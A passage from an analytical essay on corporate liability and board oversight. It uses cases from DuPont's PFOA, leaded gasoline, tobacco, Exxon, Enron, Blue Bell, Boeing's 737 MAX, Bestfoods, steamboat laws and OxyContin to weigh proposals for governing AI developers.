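Courts could make delay expensive by charging interest from the time of the harm. Many American courts already add some interest, but it is usually simple interest, and state laws often cap it. At 9.8%, a dollar owed since 1984 grows to about $4 by 2017 with simple interest and to about $22 with compound interest. If DuPont had expected to repay even the low estimate of health costs with full compound interest, polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 5%. Earlier payment would also have lowered the threshold, from 19% to 7.4% if every payment had come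 ten years sooner.

Their other proposals include a tax on secret settlements, court orders that make companies pay for research into the risks they create, and a rule that companies must prove long-lasting chemicals safe before selling them. They admit that the last would be hard to put into practice. Europe has been more cautious than the United States and still has not brought such chemicals under control, partly because regulators need a lot of evidence to classify a chemical as persistent.

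### Leaded gasoline

General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead in the early 1920s as an additive to stop engines from knocking. Executives knew from the start that the liquid was dangerous to handle. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, who was running General Motors, wrote to his brother Irénée, the president of DuPont, that the additive was very poisonous and that skin contact could cause lead poisoning almost immediately.

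In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for gasoline at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became mentally disturbed. About 80% of those affected had convulsions and five workers died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the medical evidence. The manufacturers paused production, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference to decide what to do.

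The public had already heard the case against the additive. A month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned in a speech covered by The New York Times that lead poisoning from gasoline would "come on so insidiously" that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. His forecast was very accurate, and *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech at length.

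The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban on leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might cause slower forms of poisoning and asked for further research. The government didn't pay for that research, so the industry did. For about forty years, most of the work on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He held that critics must prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

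The EPA abandoned that standard in February 1972, when it first proposed limiting lead in gasoline to protect health. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act allowed sensible precautions without irrefutable proof. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly because few published studies yet backed it. The United States banned leaded gasoline for ordinary road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. At its peak, the fuel had raised the amount of lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

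### Tobacco

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton.

On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that scientists disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that nobody had proved smoking was one of them. They also promised to put their customers' health before every other consideration and to pay for independent research.

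The cigarette companies did pay for research, but much of it looked for other causes of disease, to keep open the question of whether smoking was to blame. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, described the strategy: "Doubt is our product." The same company's top lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

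The documents came out that same year, when a paralegal who had copied thousands of Brown & Williamson's papers passed them on. A lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the industry to produce millions more pages. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to put their documents online.

The sum was huge, but it did little to punish the shareholders. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the same week, so smokers paid a large part of it. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, but an appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits. Strine's complaint that shareholders keep what they earned from harmful products closely fits this case.

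### Exxon's climate projections

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. A 1968 study for the oil industry's trade association had already linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses that study as an example in its case for making AI developers more open.

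Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's science was. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists, found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003, and compared each one with the temperatures that followed.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 (83%) agreed. When Supran and colleagues corrected for the difference between the carbon dioxide emissions the scientists had assumed and actual emissions, the share was 75% on either count. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists.

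The figures of 63% to 83% are the share of projections that passed a test, not the accuracy of a typical projection. A forecast with wide error bars also passes more easily than a precise one. A separate measure avoids this problem by scoring each forecast from zero, if it is no better than predicting no change, to 100%, if it matches perfectly. The company's projections averaged 67% on this measure, compared with 69% for independent scientists' projections.

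Executives meanwhile told the public something different. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Exxon had used its own model in 1982 to estimate a 1.3°C difference between the effects of 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how those effects would differ, because the models were "not that good".

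Exxon rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that those who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that the company's understanding of the climate developed along with everyone else's. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that he also pointed to the more than 50 peer-reviewed publications that came out of the research. He told Axios that critics had presented well-meant internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. Exxon has also accused Naomi Oreskes of a conflict of interest because she had consulted for a law firm that sues oil companies. The law firm said that it had paid her for three and a half hours' work in 2017 and that she had done none since. Supran and colleagues wrote that the law firm had no part in their study.

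Spitler is right that the science was no secret. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic scientists did, which implies that it knew no more. This is a good answer to the charge that the company hid its research. But publishing technical papers does not excuse Raymond and Tillerson for telling the public that the science could not support conclusions their own scientists had reached.

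Whether this conduct was illegal is a separate question. In 2019 Exxon won a case in New York over claims that it had misled investors about climate change. In October 2026 the Supreme Court took up a bid by Exxon and the oil company Suncor to block a lawsuit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

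### What recurs and what differs

In each case, people inside the company had good reason to worry long before it stopped or paid. DuPont's largest settlement came 33 years after the 1984 meeting. The tobacco settlement came 45 years after Teague's review, and the American ban on leaded gasoline came 71 years after the deaths at Bayway. Boulder sued 41 years after Black's briefing. The companies tended to say that the evidence was incomplete, which was usually true, and to keep selling while research continued. They had little reason to hurry that research, and DuPont had a reason to avoid it.

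The cases differ in who else knew, and this affects which remedy would have worked. Residents of Parkersburg, the town near DuPont's plant, knew nothing about PFOA. If DuPont had published its tap-water results in 1984, they could have changed their water supply, called in scientists and sued. But newspaper readers knew about leaded gasoline in 1925, and anyone could read about global warming in a library in the 1980s, so disclosure would have added little in those cases. For lead, the United States needed a regulator that could act before the proof was complete, and it did not have one until the 1970s.

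Tobacco falls in between. Shapira and Zingales observe that smokers presumably knew smoking was bad for them and chose it anyway, while nobody in Parkersburg chose to drink PFOA. That is fair for people who started smoking after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, although the companies were working hard to cast doubt on it, and people addicted to nicotine have less choice.

Dario Amodei's warning about cigarette and opioid companies that kept quiet about dangers therefore covers only part of the problem. An AI developer that published every worrying test result would avoid DuPont's mistake, but it could still end up like the makers of leaded gasoline, who kept selling it for decades after a famous scientist had publicly explained its dangers.

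The cost of reducing the harm varied just as much. DuPont could have kept its product and prevented much of the harm for $1 million a year. Exxon had no such option, because burning oil produces carbon dioxide and nobody in 1982 could have replaced oil cheaply. It therefore makes sense to judge DuPont more harshly than Exxon for continuing to sell, and to judge Exxon mainly for what its executives said.

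### The companies missing from the record

Most of these records became public because somebody sued or leaked them. A chemical company that bought the incinerator in 1984 would have had fewer victims, probably no lawsuit, and no reason to open its files. This kind of evidence therefore includes almost no careful companies, and we can't infer from four bad cases whether the conduct in them is normal or rare. Shapira and Zingales say they want to explain how companies come to pollute illegally, and they make no claim about how often it happens.

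They chose DuPont because it looked like one of the companies least likely to misbehave. It was old, rich and proud of its science, with a distinguished board. If the usual deterrents failed there, they could fail at many other companies. This is a good argument that such failures are possible, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how common they are, because the choice was limited to companies whose files had already become public.

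DuPont shows how misleading one set of files can be. In 1988, while it was still releasing PFOA into the Ohio River, it announced that it would stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The danger to the ozone layer was public, governments had just signed a treaty on it, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The same management could be responsible about one chemical and reckless about another, depending on outside scrutiny and the cost of acting responsibly.

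The record also leaves out companies that behaved worse. Some settle early and pay victims to stay silent, and others train their staff to write nothing down. DuPont tried secrecy and shredding, and its conduct might have stayed hidden if its lawyer had been more careful with email. So the lawsuits leave out good companies and bad ones that hid their conduct well, and nobody knows which group is larger.

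The 11,000 reports from the EPA's amnesty are rare evidence about companies that nobody had sued. They suggest that chemical companies commonly kept quiet about possible risks. But reporting a possible risk late is a much smaller failing than what DuPont did, and the total doesn't show how many of those chemicals hurt anyone.

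## Inquiries and court cases after corporate failures: what boards missed

DuPont's managers knew that PFOA was in the town's water. In other corporate failures, the directors, whose job is to supervise the managers, learned of the danger too late or never asked about it. Investigations of Enron, the ice cream maker Blue Bell and the aircraft maker Boeing show how this can happen.

### Enron's hedge

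Enron traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as natural gas. It wanted to take more risk than its finances allowed. The entities that Strine describes, which held little except Enron stock, were supposed to cover its trading losses.

Suppose an entity owns 10 million Enron shares worth $80 each, or $800 million, and promises to cover up to $500 million of losses on a set of trades. The trades then lose $500 million, investors get worried, and the share price falls to $20. The entity's shares are now worth $200 million, so it can't pay the other $300 million.

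The arrangement would not have protected Enron even if the share price had held steady. The entity would have paid Enron with Enron's own shares, so Enron's shareholders would still have borne the loss. A real hedge needs another party, such as a bank, that can pay with its own money even when Enron is in trouble.

Strine thinks most of the directors were respectable people who had no idea how the hedge worked. New directors tend to assume that longer-serving directors understand a complicated agenda item, but the longer-serving directors may be just as confused and too embarrassed to ask.

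US Senate investigators concluded in 2002 that Enron's directors had seen many signs of questionable practices and ignored them. The board had waived the company's code of conduct so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The chairman of the audit committee was a former professor of accounting, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain the board's failure.

### The duty of oversight, from Caremark to Blue Bell

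A 1963 Delaware decision suggested that directors need not look for wrongdoing until something makes them suspicious. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen took a stricter view in a case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also warned that a claim that directors had failed to do this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for shareholders to win on.

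Directors can breach this duty of oversight either by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

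The Blue Bell case tested the minimum a board must do. In early 2015 the company's ice cream gave customers listeria, a bacterial infection, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors, but the lower court dismissed the case. According to JD Supra's summary, the court reasoned that the complaint cast doubt on how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not on whether the company had one.

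In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, in an opinion that Strine wrote as Chief Justice. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had:

- no board committee for food safety;
- no rule that managers must keep the board informed about it;
- no schedule for the board to consider it;
- no sign in the minutes that managers had passed on the warnings they received before the deaths;
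- a habit of giving the board good news about food safety and leaving out the bad;
- no regular discussion of the subject at board meetings.

Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food safety regulations. The court answered that complying with rules about the company's operations did not show that the directors were monitoring food safety. Food safety is "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream, so its directors have to try to monitor it, though they have wide freedom in how they do so. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that anyone was liable, but Blue Bell could easily have met the standard it set.

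### How Boeing built the 737 MAX

The fullest account of Boeing's board is *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling by the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn. Shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages from the company before filing their complaint. Zurn had to take their allegations as true at that stage, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

In 2010 Airbus announced a fuel-efficient rival to Boeing's 737. Boeing could design a new plane, which might take ten years, or put larger engines on the 737 in six. The board chose the larger engines in August 2011. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how the change would affect safety. The directors mostly wanted to know how fast and how cheaply Boeing could do it.

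A modified plane also needed less certification, and airlines could retrain their pilots on a tablet computer instead of in a flight simulator. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

The larger engines tended to tilt the plane's nose too far up. To correct this, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS acted only if the plane was both at a steep angle to the oncoming air and under strong acceleration. In 2016 Boeing let the angle alone trigger it, and MCAS took that angle from a single sensor on the outside of the plane. Failures of such sensors led to more than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down, and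 could do so repeatedly.

Boeing engineers proposed a way to detect false readings in 2013, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Boeing concluded in its analysis that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the company. A sensible reason for this, which Shavell also gives for liability, is that the company knows its own product best. But the House committee found several cases in which such employees at Boeing knew of possible safety problems and did not alert the FAA.

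Boeing gave the FAA a safety assessment of MCAS in 2014 and never updated it, although it made the program more powerful two years later. Boeing's chief technical pilot urged the FAA to leave MCAS out of the agency's report on pilot training, and the FAA did. As a result, U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials gave pilots no specific information about the program. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud the following year.

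AI regulation depends on companies' own tests in much the same way. An agency that can't repeat a developer's tests has to trust the people who ran them, and those people may know how much a bad result would hurt their employer.

### What Boeing's board did between the crashes

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA soon estimated that without a change to MCAS the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told the directors that the plane was safe and blamed the airline's crew and repair shops.

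The board first met to discuss the crash 25 days after it happened, in a phone call that Muilenburg described as optional. Nobody took minutes. The December board meeting dealt mainly with getting production back on schedule. In February 2019 the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs. On March 10 a second plane crashed, in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people.

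Boeing's board had almost the same gaps as Blue Bell's. No committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk in general, concentrated on finance and production. When Zurn asked where the board had required managers to report safety problems, Boeing's lawyer couldn't point to any written requirement. Managers brought such problems to the board when they thought it necessary.

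The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, and the lead director's public statements helped the shareholders do this. After the second crash, the lead director told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first one and had considered grounding the plane. According to the complaint, both statements were false. Zurn allowed the shareholders to pursue their main claim, both that the directors had no system to monitor safety and that they ignored the warning of the first crash.

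### The settlement and the missing bolts

Boeing's directors settled the shareholders' lawsuit for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and their insurers paid all of it (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). The company recovered only about 1% of the more than $20 billion it estimated it had lost from the crashes. The shareholders' lawyer admitted that it would have been very hard to prove that the directors' bad faith led to the first crash. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger.

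Boeing also promised to change how it ran itself:

- At least three directors would have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.
- The chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year.
- Different people would serve as chief executive and chair of the board.
- Safety would continue to count in setting executives' pay.
- Employees who did certification work for the FAA could take concerns to a neutral ombudsperson in confidence.

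The company had to keep an ombudsperson for five years and the other measures for at least four. One shareholder, Walter Ryan, objected that the directors should pay something themselves, if only to deter others. Zurn replied that no court had found the directors liable, and that winning at trial might have brought more money but none of these reforms.

Soon after the reforms, in January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back or recorded the work. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

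By then Boeing's board had a safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all were red flags. Zurn found that many described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and that others were unrelated to the missing bolts. Treating every report as a red flag would give directors a reason not to ask for reports.

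A more serious warning was that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023, managers reported that two years of effort had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a problem that managers were working on, not one that directors were ignoring. After the blowout, the FAA's audit listed 97 alleged breaches of its rules.

The new committee didn't prevent a serious manufacturing failure, but it responded much faster, meeting within a day. The FAA was also faster, moving within hours to ground 171 planes.

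### Strine's proposals, tested on the three companies

Strine wants every director to understand how the company makes money, and in particular how it makes money with AI. If a bank uses AI to screen borrowers, its directors should see the system work as both a loan officer and a customer would. They should also find out what keeps race and gender out of its decisions. Asking how the company made money could have exposed the hedge at Enron. But Blue Bell's directors presumably already knew how their company made money from ice cream. Boeing's directors knew that airlines wanted a plane that pilots could fly with little retraining, but they apparently never asked what the engineers had to do to provide one. Asking how a company makes money protects the public only if directors then ask what could go wrong.

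His idea of a committee for the main risks of the company's industry fits Blue Bell and Boeing well. Several American airlines already had board safety committees, so the idea was neither new nor impractical. It fits Enron badly because Enron's main risks were financial, and it already had an audit committee whose members were there to understand them.

Strine also wants boards to judge their own skills honestly and members to leave when the board needs different skills. One Boeing director, a lobbyist, had served for more than 20 years. But new members with the right background may not be enough. Another director, Arthur Collins, had begun every board meeting at the medical device company Medtronic with product safety. According to the complaint, he did not recommend that Boeing devote a whole meeting to quality until after the second crash.

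The next proposal is for directors to use AI to check their own thinking and look for signs of trouble. Strine suggests that AI might have detected opioid sales growing faster than the illnesses that justify the drugs. It might also have flagged that Enron was insuring itself with its own shares. But people inside Blue Bell and Boeing had already found the danger, so AI would have helped those boards only if it had access to information that managers were not passing on.

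Strine argues that employees won't believe speeches about ethics if their income depends only on sales. Enron's executives held many stock options, which rewarded them for keeping the share price up. When Boeing's board removed Muilenburg, it let him keep stock awards worth about $38.6 million that he had not yet fully earned. The court did not base its Blue Bell ruling on pay. Linking bonuses to safety is a reasonable remedy, but someone has to choose how to measure safety. The shareholders who sued over the door plug claimed that Boeing had rewarded executives for "illusory" commitments to safety.

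Strine's last proposal is to turn the board's pay committee into a workforce committee, which would listen to employees who raise concerns in good faith. Boeing is the best argument for it. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory warned that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He said he had seen the military shut down operations over less. His superior replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization." Zurn found no sign that this or any similar complaint had reached the board. At Blue Bell, too, bad news from the factories might have reached the board if employees could have reported it without going through managers. At Enron, a vice president named Sherron Watkins did warn the chairman about the accounting in August 2001, but the company was bankrupt by December. Strine concedes that employees are sometimes wrong, so the committee would have to investigate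 what it hears.

### How much the duty of oversight can do

Shareholders rarely win these cases. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith is difficult to plead even after a major accident. There is a case for keeping it difficult, because capable people might refuse to serve if directors had to pay for every accident, and hindsight makes almost any warning look obvious. But directors who know that they will probably win, and that insurers will pay if they settle, risk little of their own money.

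The duty may have more effect through the advice lawyers give. After the 2021 ruling, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) urged boards to oversee safety and to keep records that prove it. Zurn had assumed that if Boeing's documents contained no evidence of oversight, there had been none. That assumption reverses the incentive at DuPont, where a lawyer taught staff to avoid leaving a paper trail. It could also lead boards to create committees that mainly produce minutes. In March 2025, Delaware limited most shareholder inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers, which will make it harder to find out whether those records reflect real oversight.

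A more basic objection is that directors owe this duty to the company. The $237.5 million went to Boeing, not to the families of the 346 people who died, though the criminal settlement set aside $500 million for them. Under this duty, harm to outsiders matters mainly when it costs the company money or breaks the law. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, but Zurn distinguishes legal risks from business risks, over which courts give directors almost complete freedom.

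That distinction is important for AI because no specific law yet covers many of the dangers people fear from it. A board that accepts such a danger after discussing it could probably defend the choice as a business decision. It would find it much harder to defend ignoring repeated reports that the company had skipped a safety measure required by statute. Laws like California's could therefore make boards more careful even where the state seldom imposes a penalty.

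Finally, directors depend on managers for most of what they know. Boeing's directors heard about the first crash mainly from a chief executive who wanted to keep the plane flying, and OpenAI's board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A safety committee that hears only from the chief executive's staff has the same weakness. Safety committees need direct access to safety engineers and outside auditors, and the authority to order an investigation while the product is still on sale.

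## Statistical studies of liability, regulation and antitrust

Economists try to isolate a law's effect by comparing places where the law changed with places where it didn't, because too many other things change at the same time in a single company's history. If pollution rises by 3% in states where a court weakens liability and falls by 4% in other states, the usual estimate is that weaker liability raised pollution by 7 percentage points. That estimate is right only if pollution would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, and most disputes about these studies are about whether that assumption holds.

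### Strine's liability proposals and the Bestfoods ruling

Strine would begin with strict liability for any company whose AI harms someone. Later, the law might allow a defence to a company that could prove that its managers understand how the AI typically behaves where they use it; that experience has shown the AI to be safe, and safer than human judgment alone; that the AI gives no weight to improper factors such as race; and that people, rather than the software, govern how the company develops and uses it. This would be a form of negligence law, and Strine recommends the work of the law professor Mihailis Diamantis on a negligence standard for AI. Strine's version would require the company to prove that it took care, instead of requiring the victim to prove carelessness as in an ordinary negligence case.

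His second proposal would pass liability up the chain of ownership and in the end to individual investors. It responds to the way large companies often put a risky business into a subsidiary with little money, sometimes offshore, so that victims can't reach the rest of the group. Courts would keep moving up the chain until they found a company with human investors, a human board and enough money to pay in full. They would also move past the companies that some American states allow to operate without human managers.

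The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provides a good test of part of this. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the EPA can make the owners or operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. An average cleanup costs $43 million, which may be more than a subsidiary owns. Before 1998, the federal appeals courts disagreed for years about when the parent company had to pay. In some regions it was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader standards. A parent that supervises a subsidiary in the normal way owes nothing unless it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest.

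Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how pollution changed after the ruling, using the reports on toxic chemicals that plants filed with the EPA from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They mainly compared plants with the same parent. If a company owned one plant in California, where the ruling weakened liability, and another in Ohio, where it didn't, they tested whether pollution from the California plant rose relative to pollution from the Ohio one.

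In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. Akey and Appel found no sign that these plants produced more or hired more people. But the plants made 15% to 17% fewer process changes that reduce waste, such as upgrading a conveyor belt to stop it losing cobalt. This looks like DuPont's decision about the incinerator, made on a smaller scale at thousands of plants.

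The details also fit the theory. A parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay, and the increase in pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, did not pollute more. Investors also bid up shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling, which gained about 1% more than others around the day the justices heard arguments. There was no similar gain when the court announced its decision.

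The exact figure may be off because companies report their own emissions. Also, about 85% of the records show no waste going into the ground, which makes percentage changes sensitive to how the calculation handles zeros. Akey and Appel found a similar increase among plants that already polluted the ground before the ruling, so the zeros probably don't explain the result. A more serious worry is that there are only eleven court regions, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could look like an effect of the ruling. The result held when Akey and Appel dropped each region in turn. They measured pounds of waste, not illness, so we can't tell how much harm the extra pollution did.

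This is good evidence for the first part of Strine's second proposal, making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, and it suggests that doing so would reduce output only slightly. But it is hardly evidence for making individual investors liable. A parent appoints a subsidiary's directors and approves its budget, so it can insist on cleaner equipment. Someone with $5,000 in an index fund can do neither, and limited liability is what allows that person to own a small piece of hundreds of companies without watching any of them. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had a milder form of liability, called "double liability", under which they could lose roughly the value of their shares a second time if the bank failed. With a cap of that kind, investors would know their maximum loss in advance, which they would not under Strine's proposal.

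Evidence from Bestfoods can't show whether strict liability works better than negligence, because Superfund liability was strict both before and after the ruling. Akey and Appel cite earlier research that links strict liability with fewer environmental accidents. But states choose their own liability rules, and a state that adopts strict liability may also be getting tougher on polluters in other ways.

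### Steamboat boilers

In 1838 Congress tried something close to Strine's reversed burden of proof. Steamboat boilers were bursting and killing passengers, mostly on the Mississippi and its tributaries, where 207 of the 272 steamboat accidents listed in a congressional document happened. Under the 1838 law, courts had to presume the owner negligent whenever a boiler burst, unless the owner could prove otherwise. The law also provided for inspections, but the inspector's duty was to inspect "when called upon for that purpose", and the owner called and paid the inspector.

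The law had little visible effect. One likely reason is that an explosion often destroyed both the boat, which might be its owners' most valuable possession, and the best evidence of what went wrong. Another is that an owner could choose a lenient inspector.

Congress tried again in August 1852. Seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law set standards for boiler construction, safety valves and operating pressures, and it required licences for the people who ran passenger steamboats. It also barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger boat that did not comply, so an owner who failed an inspection now lost business immediately, even if no one had died.

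The early results looked very good. In *The New Steamboat Law*, an 1853 letter in Scientific American, one of the law's promoters wrote that he believed no passenger had been killed or hurt on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months. More than 500 people had died there in the same months of 1852.

Those figures exaggerate what the law did. The writer was proud of his part in passing it, and seven months is a short time to judge by when one explosion can kill a hundred people. Legislators also tend to act after unusually bad years, so an ordinary year afterwards will look like a success whatever they do. Scientific American reported that explosions still killed 80 people on American steamboats in 1860, and that another 45 died soon afterwards when the *H. R. W. Hill* blew up at Baton Rouge.

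*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* is a more careful statistical study that measures explosions and deaths on the western rivers relative to the amount of travel. Passenger travel there more than tripled between 1838 and 1852, so deaths could rise even as each journey got safer, which is roughly what happened. Boilers had been getting steadily safer per mile travelled since the 1820s. Unlike the 1838 law, the 1852 law initially brought a dramatic further drop in explosions.

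The same study suggests that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal rules. In the 1830s the government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia on why boilers burst, and engineers could use the results even if no rule required it. Officials also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the controversy over the Evans safety guard, a device that the Treasury introduced on the western rivers under the new law. In April 1865, with the inspection system long established, the boilers of the overloaded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people.

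If I relied on the 1853 letter alone, I would judge the law too generously, but comparing the two laws is still useful.

### OxyContin and the three-part prescription form

The opioid study has much better data than the steamboat studies and a more unusual natural experiment. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in January 1996. It marketed the drug to family doctors for long-term pain and falsely claimed that it carried a low risk of abuse. At the time, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on three-part forms, with one copy for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for the state. Doctors disliked the paperwork and, even more, the idea of officials reading it.

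Before the launch, Purdue paid for focus groups with doctors, and the resulting report advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, obtained this report and Purdue's launch plan through public records requests. They used death certificates from 1983 to 2017 to compare overdoses in the five triplicate states with those everywhere else.

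Before 1996 the five states had the higher overdose rate. Within a few years they had the lower one. By 2000, other states were receiving more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person. The extra deaths in those states grew over time:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year, in states without the forms |
|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 |

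Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had used the forms in 1996. The gap kept growing after 2004, by which time all five states had dropped the forms. Purdue aimed its sales visits at doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, so states that began with little marketing continued to get less of it. After Purdue made OxyContin pills harder to crush in 2010, many people who had been misusing them switched to heroin and later to fentanyl, which made the early difference between the states even more deadly.

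Indiana and Michigan abolished similar forms in 1994, just before the launch, and overdoses there rose about as fast as in states that had never had the forms. If the forms had protected patients by teaching doctors lasting habits of caution, these two states should have done better. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the marketing mattered more than the habits.

Five states is still a small number, and four of them are among the largest in the country. When Alpert and colleagues picked other groups of five states at random, they never found one with such slow growth in overdoses throughout. They also found larger effects when they compared the four big states only with other big states. But their earliest state-by-state figures on Purdue's marketing are from 2013, so the claim that Purdue avoided the five states at the start, in the 1990s, rests on its plans and on where the drug sold.

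*Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (Kaestner, 2023) argues that conceptual and empirical problems leave the evidence largely uninformative about OxyContin's role. Kaestner thinks the drug accounts for some of the deaths, but only as part of a general rise in prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. This is a serious alternative, but sales of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms mostly didn't cover, count against it. Sales per person were almost the same in both groups of states. If the five states had simply been more cautious about opioids in general, they should have used less hydrocodone too.

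Kaestner's criticism is stronger when applied to the study's most quoted number, that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in overdose deaths since 1996. The 34% comes from comparing actual states, while the 79% is an estimate for a hypothetical country without OxyContin, and even the five states had some. Neither figure accounts for the pain the drug relieved, because Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure it. A rule that makes a dangerous drug harder to prescribe also makes it harder to get for patients who need it, much as slow drug approval can.

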